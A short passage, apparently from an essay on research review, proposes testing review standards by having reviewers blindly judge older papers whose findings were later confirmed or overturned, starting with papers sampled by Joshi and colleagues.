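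The standards also need testing. Researchers could give reviewers older papers whose findings later work has confirmed or overturned, hide the outcomes, and see which standard best separates the two groups. They could start with the papers sampled by Joshi and colleagues, who have already looked for evidence of replication.
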